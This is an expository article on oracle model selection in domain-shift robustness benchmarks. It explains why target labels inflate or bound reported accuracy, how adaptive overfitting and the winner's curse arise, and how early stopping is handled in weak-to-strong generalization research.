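# Oracle model selection in robustness benchmarks: what best-case results show and how they distort comparisons between adaptation methods

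## What is oracle model selection, and why is choosing a model hard when the test data have shifted?

Oracle model selection means choosing among trained models by their accuracy on labelled examples of the data they will be tested on. The term comes from research on robustness, where a model learns from one kind of data and then has to work on another. The person who deploys the model usually has no labels for the new data, but researchers using public benchmarks do. Many of them use those labels to pick the model whose score they publish, often as an estimate of the best a method could achieve.

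Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, give a simple example. A team has a classifier that recognises animals in photographs and needs it to work on drawings. The team has a collection of drawings, but they are not labelled with the animals they show. The labelled photographs are the source data, the drawings are the target data, and the classifier before any adjustment to drawings is the source-only model.

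The team can try to improve the classifier by adapting it. Every adaptation method has hyperparameters, which are settings the team must choose before training starts. One example is the learning rate, which controls how much the model's weights change at each update. Training also produces a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points, and the last one is not always the best. A configuration is one choice of hyperparameters together with one checkpoint, and each configuration gives one candidate model. The candidate pool is the set of all configurations that the team trains and compares.

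When the data have not shifted, choosing a model from the pool is routine. The team keeps some labelled examples out of training as a validation set, measures every candidate on them and takes the best. This works because the validation examples come from the same distribution as the future test examples, so validation accuracy estimates test accuracy. But if the validation set contains photographs and the team needs a model for drawings, validation accuracy may not be a good estimate of accuracy on the drawings.

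### Why a source validation set stops being a reliable guide

The two accuracies can lie far apart. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, worked with PACS, a benchmark of 9,991 images in seven classes and four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. In each run one style served as the target and the other three as the source. A search over 100 configurations looked for the highest score on source validation data, and the winning score averaged about 94%. The selected configurations then reached 93% on photographs, 77% on art paintings, 71% on cartoons and 53% on sketches. (These figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the separate classes.)

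A drop of that size can lead to the wrong choice only when candidates lose different amounts, because that can change their ranking. If every candidate lost 40 points on sketches, the best candidate on the source would still be the best on sketches.

*WOODS*, a set of time-series benchmarks by Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), includes a dataset where the ranking of models on the source reverses on the target. Each signal has a low-frequency part and a high-frequency part, and the task is to assign it to one of two classes. The low-frequency part matches the label 80% of the time in one source domain and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the target. The high-frequency part matches it 75% of the time in all three. A model that relies on the low frequencies therefore scores about 85% on the source and 10% on the target, while one that relies on the high frequencies scores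 75% on both. Source validation selects the low-frequency model, and more validation examples would only make that choice more certain. All nine training methods tested scored near 10% on the target under source validation, where guessing would give 50%.

That dataset is an artificial worst case, in which the relation between input and label itself changes. Covariate shift is milder because only the inputs change. For example, a drawn horse looks different from a photographed one but is still a horse. Even then, cross-validation on source data is biased, as *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) points out, but the bias is not always severe. In a second experiment, Zaveri trained 64 configurations on each of eight tasks and measured their accuracy on the target data. The tasks came from VLCS, which combines four collections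 of photographs, and Office-Home, which shows 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles. The rank correlation between source validation and target accuracy averaged 0.87, where 1 means an identical order. So source validation was good at weeding out poor configurations. But a correlation across all the configurations is weaker evidence that it can rank the few strongest, which are the ones a researcher has to choose between.

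Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) argue in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that choosing hyperparameters is itself a learning problem, at least as hard as fitting the model, and that it requires an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. Without a shift, the assumption is that both come from the same distribution, which rarely needs to be stated. Once the data have shifted, several assumptions are possible, and there is no obvious way to tell which is right.

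### What data each setting allows

The assumptions a researcher can try out depend on the available target data. Three settings cover most of the benchmarks. The definitions below follow Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz and a survey by Xiao and Snoek (2024), *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*.

| Setting | Data available for training | Target data available for adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Domain generalization | Labelled data from several source domains | None |
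| Unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) | Labelled source data | Unlabelled target data, during training |
| Test-time adaptation (TTA) | Labelled source data | Unlabelled target data, as they arrive for prediction |

In domain generalization, the team has no examples from the target domain. It may have labelled photographs, paintings and cartoons, and hope that whatever holds across these also holds for sketches. One of the two standard selection rules is training-domain validation. The team splits each source domain into training and validation parts, pools the validation parts, and chooses the configuration with the highest accuracy on the pool. This assumes that the target resembles the mixture of sources.

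Leave-one-domain-out validation imitates the shift instead. With three source domains, the team trains three models with the same hyperparameters, leaving a different domain out of each, and tests each model on the domain it lacked. It then picks the hyperparameters with the highest average score and retrains on all three domains. This assumes that the source and target domains are drawn from one population of domains, so that performance on cartoons after training on photographs and paintings helps predict performance on sketches. The method requires extra training, and it tunes the hyperparameters for a slightly different problem, because each trial model is trained on two domains and the final model on three.

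The original example is a case of UDA because the team has unlabelled drawings during training. The team can run every candidate on the drawings and examine its predictions, for instance how confident they are, but cannot count the errors without labels.

In TTA the classifier is already in use and updates itself on drawings as they come in. Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) fed their models ten images at a time in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*. Some TTA methods also assume that the source data are unavailable, for reasons such as privacy, so there isn't even a source validation set. A configuration here is mainly a choice of update settings, such as learning rate and momentum, and the researcher compares accuracy over a whole stream of test images.

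None of the three settings provides target labels.

### The definition, and a small example

Let $C$ be a finite candidate pool, and let $A_T(c)$ be the accuracy of configuration $c$ on a labelled target sample. Oracle selection takes the configuration

$$c_{\text{oracle}} = \arg\max_{c \in C} A_T(c).$$

A label-free selection rule $r$ gives each configuration a score $s_r(c)$, computed without target labels, and takes the configuration $c_r$ with the highest score. Source validation is the special case in which the score is accuracy on held-out source data. The oracle gap of the rule is the target accuracy that it gives up:

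$$G_r = A_T(c_{\text{oracle}}) - A_T(c_r).$$

Suppose the team has three configurations with these (invented) accuracies:

| Configuration | Source validation: photographs | Target: drawings |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 61% |
| B | 93% | 70% |
| C | 88% | 66% |

With source validation, the team picks A, which gets 61% on drawings. With oracle selection, it picks B, which gets 70%, so the oracle gap is 9 points. The team chooses from the same three trained models both times, and only the information it uses to choose differs.

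The gap depends on both the selection rule and the pool of configurations. A pool with a single configuration has a gap of zero, however bad that configuration is, because the gap is measured only against configurations that were trained. Zaveri calls this gap "measured target regret". Over the eight tasks with 64 configurations each, it averaged 0.94 points for training-domain validation and 2.06 points for leave-one-domain-out validation, so the rule that imitates a shift did worse on these tasks. The gaps were small even though performance varied within each pool, where the best configuration beat the median one by 2.8 to 9.5 points, depending on the task.

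The gap cannot be negative if both choices come from the same trained models and the same target examples are used for choosing and scoring. Published comparisons do not always meet these conditions. In *A Reproducible and Realistic Evaluation of Partial Domain Adaptation Methods*, Salvador, Fatras and colleagues (2022) studied a form of UDA in which the target contains only some of the source classes. They chose hyperparameters using one run per setting, then retrained the chosen settings with three random seeds. On a benchmark where models adapt between synthetic and real images, the PADA method averaged 54.6% with the oracle's choice and 56.8% with a label-free rule's choice. The researchers attribute the oracle's lower score to bad luck in the single tuning run, and the difference is within the spread across seeds.

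### One word for several procedures

The definition doesn't specify which target examples the labels come from, what counts as a candidate, or how often the researcher may choose. Papers differ on these points but still call the result "oracle".

Studies differ in whether they choose the oracle model and report its accuracy on the same target examples. Salvador and colleagues used all target samples for both. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz split the target domain, chose on 20% of it and reported accuracy on the other 80%. Musgrave and colleagues also reported on target examples kept out of both training and selection, and they remark that UDA papers usually report accuracy on the target training set because the usual benchmarks have no other target set. Choosing and reporting on the same examples can inflate the score through adaptive overfitting, because the choice may fit those particular examples.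 Reporting on separate examples removes this inflation, but the choice still uses knowledge of the target that a real user would lack.

The number of candidate models can depend heavily on whether intermediate checkpoints count. Twenty training runs with 50 saved checkpoints each give 1,000 candidates, but only 20 if just the final models count. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz considered only final models. They tried 20 hyperparameter settings per method, trained for a fixed number of steps, and checked each setting against the target labels once. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues did the same for their artificial datasets but found it unsuitable for real ones, where they train past the point of overfitting and the last checkpoint is often poor. For the real datasets, they used source validation to pick a checkpoint within each run and target labels only to choose among runs, which keeps the number of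 checks against the target labels the same.

Published work has been less strict. Salvador and colleagues reviewed six partial domain adaptation methods and found that five had used target labels to choose the checkpoint. Two of the five, PADA and AR, tuned their other hyperparameters with a label-free rule, so a reader who checked only how they set the learning rate would not have noticed that they used target labels.

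When a benchmark has several targets, model selection can choose one model for all of them or a separate model for each. Suppose that the three models in the example must also handle paintings, on which A, B and C score 80%, 74% and 79%. An oracle that chooses separately for each target takes B for drawings and A for paintings, averaging 75%. An oracle that must use one model for both takes C and averages 72.5%. Source validation selects A in either case and averages 70.5%, so the oracle gap is 4.5 points with separate choices and 2 points with a single choice.

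Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, observed the same effect in real benchmarks. On NICO++, a collection of photographs grouped by setting, they took grass, outdoor and water scenes as targets. An oracle that chose for each target separately beat source validation by 1.26 points on average, and one that chose for all three together beat it by 0.72. With autumn, rock and dim scenes as targets, the oracle's advantage was 0.49 points when it chose separately and 0.10 when it chose jointly. Yu and colleagues argue that the joint choice also better fits the purpose of domain generalization, which is to produce one model that works across many unseen domains rather than a separate model tuned to each.

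Some researchers select models using only a few target labels. Salvador and colleagues tried this with 100 random labelled target images and found that accuracy was usually about one percentage point lower than with the full oracle. One labelled image per class was often not nearly enough. For the method BA3US on Office-Home, it lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 65.6%. Musgrave and colleagues object that anyone who has target labels should train on them, which would make the problem no longer unsupervised. Salvador and colleagues answer that hardly anyone in industry would deploy a model without some labelled data to check it, and that a team that trains on its labels still needs others for selection. The second reply seems right, but it means the method being tested no longer runs without target labels. Selection with a few labels falls between a label-free rule and an oracle, so readers need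 to know how many labels were used.

The last variant is harder to recognize as an oracle because it relies on group labels instead of target labels. In subpopulation shift, the target contains the same groups as the source but in different proportions. If most photographs of cows show pasture and most photographs of camels show sand, the rare groups are cows on sand and camels on grass, and a model can do well on average while failing on both. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group fares worst. In the common setup that *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes, the training examples have no group labels, but those in a small validation set do, and the researcher tunes hyperparameters on the worst-group error in that set. The validation images need not come from the target. The group labels can still substitute for target labels, because the researcher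 can use the accuracy on each group to calculate accuracy under any new mixture of the groups.

The oracle's advantage depends on the rule it is compared with. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared selection rules that use no group labels with an oracle that picks the model with the best worst-group accuracy. Across six datasets, models chosen by overall validation accuracy fell 15.0 points short of the oracle on average, and 30.9 points short on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. Models chosen by worst-class accuracy, which requires only ordinary class labels, fell 1.8 points short.

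## Why do researchers report oracle results, and what are they an upper bound on?

Researchers report oracle results mainly to help explain why a method did badly. The method may never have produced a good model, or it may have produced one that the selection rule didn't choose. A low score under a label-free rule can result from either.

### Separating training from selection

Gagnon-Audet and colleagues give the fullest argument for reporting oracle results. In domain generalization, a researcher has to train models that work on the target domain, then identify them without target labels. Solving both at once may be very hard, so they suggest starting with training and using target labels to check whether a method produces good models at all.

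For example, on their artificial dataset of signals with misleading low frequencies, all nine training methods scored about 10% under source validation. Under oracle selection, ERM (ordinary training on the pooled source data) scored only 12%. But IRM, which looks for features that predict the label in the same way in every source domain, reached 59%. VREx, which penalizes differences in error between the source domains, reached 64%. A model that used only the high frequencies would score 75%. So IRM and VREx had produced models that made some use of the high frequencies, but source validation had not selected them. A researcher who saw only the source-validation results might have abandoned both methods.

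The same comparison can also count against a method. On five real datasets, IRM and VREx averaged 63% and 61% under oracle selection, while ERM averaged 68%. A poor selection rule can't explain the gap, because target labels were used to select models for all three methods.

Researchers also use the oracle to measure headroom, which is how much a better selection rule could gain from existing models. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, trained 48 configurations of a small neural network on each of several biological tasks. On the Hydrophobic Core protein task, the configuration with the best validation loss had a mean squared error of 22.92 on the target, while the best of the 48 had 20.58. They concluded that selection had failed, because a better model was available.

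The oracle's choice also suggested why. It consistently had a learning rate about twice as large and a network four times as wide as validation's choice. Every protein variant in the target was fitter than the fittest one in the training data, so the model had to extrapolate, and validation examples from the training range couldn't test for that. By contrast, a better selection rule would have made almost no difference on a second protein task, Amylase. In 18 of 20 repetitions, no configuration beat a constant prediction of the training average once the researchers had removed collapsed networks.

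Headroom is a reason to look for a better selection rule, but it doesn't show that one exists. *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026) describes many models with high target accuracy that source validation missed, and suggests that another selection strategy might find them. That is plausible, but the source data may not contain the information needed to identify those models. When Nagarsekar and colleagues tried to improve selection on Hydrophobic Core by combining validation loss with a measure of the network's internal activity, the error rose by 0.73.

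Oracle information can also help researchers design selection rules. Zaveri used the target accuracies of all configurations on VLCS and Office-Home to develop a rule that shortlists configurations by pooled source validation, then ranks the shortlist by a score from leave-one-domain-out validation. Applying the rule requires no target labels, but designing it used the target labels of those two datasets, so a fair test must use other datasets.

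### The conditions Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attach

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept oracle results only under certain conditions. They see choosing hyperparameters as part of the learning problem, so they consider a method incomplete if it leaves that choice to the user. Their first recommendation is that a method should include its own way of selecting models.

They call a method without a selection rule incomplete, but they think it can still be a useful step in a research programme. For such a method, they prefer oracle selection to an improvised rule, because the oracle can reveal what the method is capable of, which a bad rule could hide.

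Their second recommendation is that researchers label oracle results as such and state how they limited access to the target. The label is meant to prevent unfair comparisons between a new method that uses the oracle and a baseline that doesn't. The limit is necessary because researchers can use target labels for much more than choosing among finished models. With unrestricted access, they could train on them. Even a researcher who saw only accuracy scores could eventually work out the labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up.

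They limited themselves to 20 queries per method for each target, one for the final checkpoint of each run. They also tried limiting the number of labelled target examples instead, but the results varied too much. Another option they mention is adding random noise to each accuracy before the researcher sees it, an idea from differential privacy (techniques for protecting individual records). Even with their limits, they don't consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark methods.

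A limit on queries does not prevent every use of the target. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues point out that a researcher may search only a narrow range of hyperparameters because they already know those values work well on the target. The recorded number of queries is still 20, but the researcher used knowledge of the target before the search began.

Recent papers still use oracle selection, with varying safeguards. *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) limits selection to one query per hyperparameter setting, on the last checkpoint. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensor data, reports oracle results alongside those from source validation and warns that the oracle results are optimistic. *PEER pressure* (2025) follows earlier work in tuning hyperparameters on the target test set, but then repeats the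 selection with ordinary source validation and with source images altered to simulate a shift. Its method still beats the baselines. This check is more informative than a warning because it tests whether the conclusion depends on the oracle.

### What the oracle bounds

Researchers often call an oracle score an upper bound. For a fixed candidate pool $C$ and a fixed target sample, this is true by definition:

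$$A_T(c_{\text{oracle}}) = \max_{c \in C} A_T(c) \geq A_T(c_r)$$

for every rule $r$ that picks a configuration from $C$. The inequality even covers rules that nobody has invented yet. But it says nothing about configurations outside the pool. If the team trains more of them and obtains a larger pool $C'$, the best score in $C'$ may be higher than the best in $C$. A label-free rule that chooses from $C'$ can then beat an oracle that chose from $C$. A rule that averages several models can also beat the oracle, because the averaged model was never a candidate.

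The size of the search matters for the same reason. Suppose a method's hyperparameter settings give target accuracies spread evenly between 50% and 70%, and the team draws settings at random. The expected accuracy of the best of $k$ draws is

$$50 + 20 \cdot \frac{k}{k+1}$$

percent, which is 60% for one draw, about 67% for five and 69% for 20. The method hasn't changed, but its oracle score has risen by 9 points. In this example most of the increase comes early, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz likewise found that trying more than 20 settings did not significantly improve their results. Twenty draws may therefore have been enough for the ranges they searched. Different ranges could still contain better models.

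Checkpoints also enlarge the pool. *Don't stop me now* (2026) compares the checkpoint that validation selects with the best one from any point in training. Training for longer or saving checkpoints more often can raise that best score but never lower it.

Because of the limits on access, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that an oracle result can be either optimistic or pessimistic. It can be optimistic because the choice uses the target, and pessimistic because the query limit reduces the number of candidates. To see how the second can happen, suppose the team with the photographs and drawings makes two training runs and saves three checkpoints from each, with these (invented) accuracies:

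| Checkpoint | Run 1: photographs | Run 1: drawings | Run 2: photographs | Run 2: drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 92% | 71% | 90% | 66% |
| Middle | 94% | 68% | 93% | 67% |
| Final | 93% | 60% | 92% | 63% |

An oracle with access to all six checkpoints picks the early one from run 1 and gets 71% on drawings. If the oracle is limited to one query per run, on the final checkpoint, it can only choose between 60% and 63%, so it gets 63%. Source validation uses no target labels, so it can still compare all six checkpoints. It picks the middle one from run 1 and gets 68%, which is 5 points higher than the limited oracle. If source validation also had to use final checkpoints, it would pick run 1 and get 60%, and the oracle's 63% would be an upper bound again.

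This mismatch occurs in DomainBed, the software that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released for comparing methods. In Facebook's *model_selection.py*, which contains the selection rules, the oracle can select only the last checkpoint of each run, while training-domain validation, which uses no target labels, can select any checkpoint. So a higher score with training-domain validation than with the oracle isn't necessarily an error. On VLCS, for example, IRM scored 78.5% with training-domain validation and 76.9% with the oracle. The difference in checkpoints may be the reason, but it may also be that the oracle selects models using one part of the target data and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reported accuracy on another.

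The oracle Gagnon-Audet and colleagues use for real data mostly avoids this problem. Because source validation picks the checkpoint within each run, the model it would choose overall is always among the oracle's candidates. A few scores are still lower under the oracle, such as IRM's on a set of sign-language videos (43.6%, compared with 45.0% under source validation), but that difference is within the margin of error.

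None of these oracles gives the highest accuracy that any model could reach on the target. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues estimate this separately by training with ERM on labelled data from all domains, including the target, which gave an average of 80% on the five real datasets. Without target data in training, ERM averaged 66% under source validation and 68% under oracle selection, so better selection from the same runs would have closed about 2 points of the 14-point gap. The rest would have to come from different training or a wider search, and some of it may be out of reach without labelled target data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask how far current methods are from the best achievable performance but leave the question open.

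### Early stopping in weak-to-strong generalization

Researchers have also used oracle selection in work on language models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studies how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, using a weaker model that supervises a stronger one as an analogy. The main difficulty in this setup is that the training labels contain mistakes.

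They first trained the weak model on true labels and had it label new examples. Then they trained the strong model, the student, on these weak labels. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on true labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between the weak model and the ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}.$$

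If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the PGR is 50%. A student that scores the same as its supervisor has a PGR of zero.

The choice of checkpoint matters because a student trained on weak labels can get better at the task at first, then start to copy the supervisor's mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on true labels often began to fall during the first pass through the training data.

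To measure the loss, Burns and colleagues tested the effect of stopping training at the checkpoint with the best accuracy on true labels. In the language tasks, this raised PGR by about 15 percentage points compared with the end of training, and by about 10 compared with early stopping on the weak labels. In reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, the gain over the end of training was typically about 5 points of PGR. In the example above, 15 points of PGR would be 4.5 points of accuracy.

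Burns and colleagues call this kind of stopping cheating and say it is not a valid method. They don't claim that a supervisor without true labels could obtain the gain. They infer that copying the supervisor's errors may be an important problem, and that better stopping rules or other ways to limit overfitting might improve results substantially. They note that the best scores may be slightly too high because their evaluations were noisy.

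They then used the oracle to test a possible remedy, an extra term in the training objective that reinforces the student's confident predictions even when the weak labels disagree. For students much larger than their supervisors, stopping on true labels beat stopping on weak labels by 15 points of PGR with ordinary training, but by only about 5 points with the extra term. This suggests the student was copying fewer of the mistakes in the weak labels, so the choice of checkpoint mattered less.

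Stopping on true labels gives an upper bound for other stopping rules applied to the same training run, but not for training with a different objective. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, adding the extra term to the objective raised the median PGR in the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, a much bigger gain than the oracle's 15 points.

Burns and colleagues also checked their results against true labels many times while developing their methods. As a safeguard, they held out about half of the language tasks and their largest model, GPT-4.

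Some later work tries to improve the weak labels, which could make the stopping point less important. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) improved both the labels and the questions in the training data, and reported a PGR of up to 100% for some models on mathematics benchmarks. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a model's internal activity to judge which weak labels are correct. But a high PGR doesn't by itself show that a method works without true labels, because a researcher may still have used them to choose the checkpoint.

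Theoretical results differ on how much early stopping can help. In the framework of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), brief training on weak labels does not converge on the right answer, no matter how much data there is. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves for a simplified model that a good stopping time exists when data are abundant, and that early stopping isn't strictly necessary when data are limited. However, proving that a good stopping time exists doesn't show how to recognise it without true labels.

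## Does the oracle's advantage come from luck on the test set or from knowledge of the target?

Both can contribute to the oracle's advantage. A test set is a finite sample, so the configuration with the highest score may be the best for the target in general, or it may just suit those particular examples. A researcher can use a second labelled sample from the target to measure how much of the advantage comes from each.

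### Splitting the oracle gap in two

The split below is simple arithmetic introduced here, not a published result. It compares three choices from the same candidate pool:

- O is the configuration with the highest accuracy on the reported test labels.
- V is the configuration with the highest accuracy on a separate labelled sample of the target.
- U is the configuration that a label-free rule selects, for instance source validation.

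Let the same letters stand for the accuracy of each configuration on the reported test labels. Then

$$\underbrace{O-U}_{\text{oracle gap}} \;=\; \underbrace{(O-V)}_{\text{adaptive overfitting}} \;+\; \underbrace{(V-U)}_{\text{value of target labels}}.$$

O and V are both chosen using target labels, but only O is chosen using the same labels that are used to compute the reported score. V can't benefit from luck on those labels, so its lead over U reflects what the researcher learned about the target.

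Suppose the team with the photographs and drawings has a second sample of labelled drawings. The other figures are the invented ones from the first example:

| Configuration | Photographs | Separate drawings | Reported drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 62% | 61% |
| B | 93% | 68% | 70% |
| C | 88% | 69% | 66% |

O is B, V is C and U is A. Of the 9-point oracle gap, 4 points come from adaptive overfitting and 5 from target labels.

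O − V is never negative, because O has the highest reported score in the pool. V − U can be negative in a single comparison if V does badly on the reported examples by chance, so a researcher should average over repeated splits of the data.

The separate sample should also be as large as the reported test set. The two samples are then interchangeable, so O and V are equally good on new target data on average, and the average difference between their reported scores is entirely inflation. With a much smaller sample, such as one labelled image per class, V is a worse choice, and O − V also includes that loss.

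Salvador and colleagues use O as their oracle. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz and Musgrave and colleagues use versions of V, so adaptive overfitting does not inflate their oracle scores.

### How luck grows with the candidate pool

The score of a single configuration is its true accuracy on the target plus a sampling error. If the true accuracy is $p$ and the test set has $n$ items, the standard error is

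$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is about 1.0 point for 70% accuracy and 2,000 items. The error of one configuration is as likely to raise its score as to lower it. But the highest of many scores usually belongs to a configuration whose error raised it, an effect known as the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), on language-model leaderboards, points out that this happens even if the pool is fixed, the test data are clean and each model takes the test only once.

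Now suppose that the pool contains 20 configurations, all with a true accuracy of 70%, and that their errors are independent. The highest of 20 independent, normally distributed errors is on average 1.87 standard errors above zero, a figure that follows from the constants in Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*. The best configuration would therefore appear to score 71.9%, about 1.9 points too much. The same calculation for other cases gives these overstatements, in percentage points:

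| Configurations in the pool | 500 test items | 2,000 test items | 10,000 test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates, roughly as the square root of its logarithm. For 1,000 candidates, such as 20 runs with 50 checkpoints each, it would be 3.3 points on a test set of 2,000 items. Quadrupling the number of test items halves the overstatement.

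In an earlier example, the best of 20 settings scored 9 points more than a single setting because the larger search had found a better one. Here, all the configurations are equally good, so the increase comes from chance. A published oracle score can include both kinds of increase, and we can't tell from the score alone how much of each it contains.

### Why shared test items reduce the effect

Assuming independent errors is pessimistic, because researchers normally test every configuration on the same items. If the sample contains many easy drawings, all the scores rise together and no configuration gains an advantage. Only errors that the configurations don't share can make one of them win by luck. If each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the average overstatement is the value for independent errors multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$.

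*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, whereas independent mistakes would have given 62%. That corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.6, which would reduce the 1.9 points in the example to about 1.2. The paper also found high similarity among models from a large random hyperparameter search, which are closer to the pools that an oracle chooses from.

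Viakhirev and colleagues directly tested the effect of sharing test questions. They ran one language model in eight configurations, which differed in the prompt and in how randomly the model picked its words. When all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the best score was on average 3.1 points too high. When the 64 questions were split so that each configuration answered its own eight, the best score was on average 18.9 points too high. Part of this sixfold increase arises because eight questions measure accuracy less precisely than 64, but that alone would multiply the errors by only 2.8.

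Similar models therefore count as fewer independent tries. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) considers a company that privately tests 27 variants of a language model and publishes the best, as Meta did before one of its Llama 4 releases. In the paper's scenarios, the best variant needs the same lead to rule out luck as the best of 5 to 19 independent variants would, depending on how similar the 27 are.

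They also warn that similarity can be misleading when a benchmark averages several test sets. In one family of models, the correlation was 0.90 over all the questions pooled but only 0.46 for the averaged score. The average weighted two test sets equally, so the smaller one, with 9% of the questions, caused 91% of the random variation. The same problem could affect robustness benchmarks that average over target domains of very different sizes.

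Differences in quality also leave less room for luck. If one configuration is clearly better than the rest, it wins on almost any sample.

### Tuning on the test set when the data have not shifted

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured adaptive overfitting in isolation, because their training, validation and test examples all came from the same distribution. An ordinary validation set is then a separate labelled sample of the target, so V and U are the same configuration and the value of target labels is zero.

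They used five benchmarks. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs, and MNIST-1D contains short signals modelled on handwritten digits. The other three are language tasks: RTE asks whether one sentence follows from another, MRPC whether two sentences mean the same, and CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical. For each benchmark they took eight architectures and carried out 30 paired runs per architecture. In every run they

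1. drew a new split of the data, with validation and test sets of equal size;
2. trained 30 configurations with random hyperparameters, including the random seed for the initial weights;
3. selected one configuration by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy;
4. compared the two on the test set.

This required 7,200 trained models per benchmark and 36,000 in total. The table gives the results, with the lowest and highest averages among the eight architectures. Run-to-run noise is the standard deviation of the validation-selected model's test accuracy across the 30 runs.

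| Benchmark | Test items per run (approx.) | Runs in which both rules tie | Mean gap (points) | Run-to-run noise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 41.2% | 0.72–1.56 | 1.76–2.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 48.3% | 0.08–0.18 | 0.21–0.29 |
| RTE | 509 | 25.8% | 1.26–2.81 | 1.75–2.73 |
| MRPC | 750 | 12.9% | 0.99–1.58 | 1.21–1.41 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 20.0% | 0.20–0.85 | 0.76–0.97 |

Selecting on the test set gave a statistically significant advantage for all 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark. Choosing among three configurations was enough to produce a significant advantage on four of the benchmarks, while CIFAR-10 required about 13.

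The advantage was nevertheless small. The best-of-30 calculation, which assumes independent errors and equally good configurations, predicts about 0.5 points on CIFAR-10, several times what Fregonara and colleagues found. On RTE it predicts about 4 points, but the largest gap was 2.8. The ties help explain why the gaps were smaller than predicted. On every benchmark, both rules had selected the same configuration in at least 90% of the ties, so the test labels could not give the oracle an advantage in those cases.

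The researchers repeated the experiment for one MNIST-1D architecture with 100 configurations per run, and the share of ties hardly changed (53%, compared with 57%). They conclude that the small search did not cause the ties. But they also enlarged the test set from about 736 examples to 10,000. Having more configurations should make ties rarer, while a larger test set should make them more common, so the two changes may have cancelled out.

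In 35 of the 40 combinations, the mean gap was smaller than the run-to-run noise, so noise is usually the larger concern when reading a single published result. Averaging over many runs reduces the noise but not the bias from test-set selection.

As a further check, they tested the configurations selected for CIFAR-10 on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 new images that other researchers had collected in the same way as the original. Configurations selected on the original test set scored 86.12%, and those selected on the validation set scored 86.16%. The advantage disappeared on the new images, as it should if it came from luck.

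The rankings barely changed either. On MNIST-1D, CIFAR-10 and RTE, the eight architectures came in the same order under both rules. On MRPC and CoLA, one adjacent pair swapped places, and in both cases the two had been within 0.3 points of each other. On every dataset, the same architecture came first under both rules. The rankings are this stable only if researchers tune every architecture by the same rule. On MNIST-1D, the second-placed network scored 64.96% with test-set selection, which would have put it ahead of the winner's 64.59% with validation selection.

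Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set may be fairly harmless for comparisons if everyone does it, and they encourage researchers to report it openly. They limit this conclusion to random search with modest budgets. Their experiments don't cover the bias that can build up when many research groups use the same test set for years.

### Selection effects in 2,047 tabular datasets

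A much larger survey found bigger effects, partly because it compared the selected model with a weaker alternative. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) studied 2,047 tabular datasets with a median of about 1,900 rows. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). In one experiment, Roth picked the best of 10 configurations by test performance and compared it with one picked at random. The selected configuration's AUC was 0.040 higher on average, and higher on 92% of the datasets.

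The advantage grew from 0.022 with five configurations to 0.044 with all 19, mostly before the tenth was added. With only one configuration there is nothing to select, so the difference should be zero, but Roth measured −0.021. Roth attributes this to noise, but a shift that consistent over 2,047 datasets suggests that the experiment scored the two sides of the comparison slightly differently, so the exact values are uncertain.

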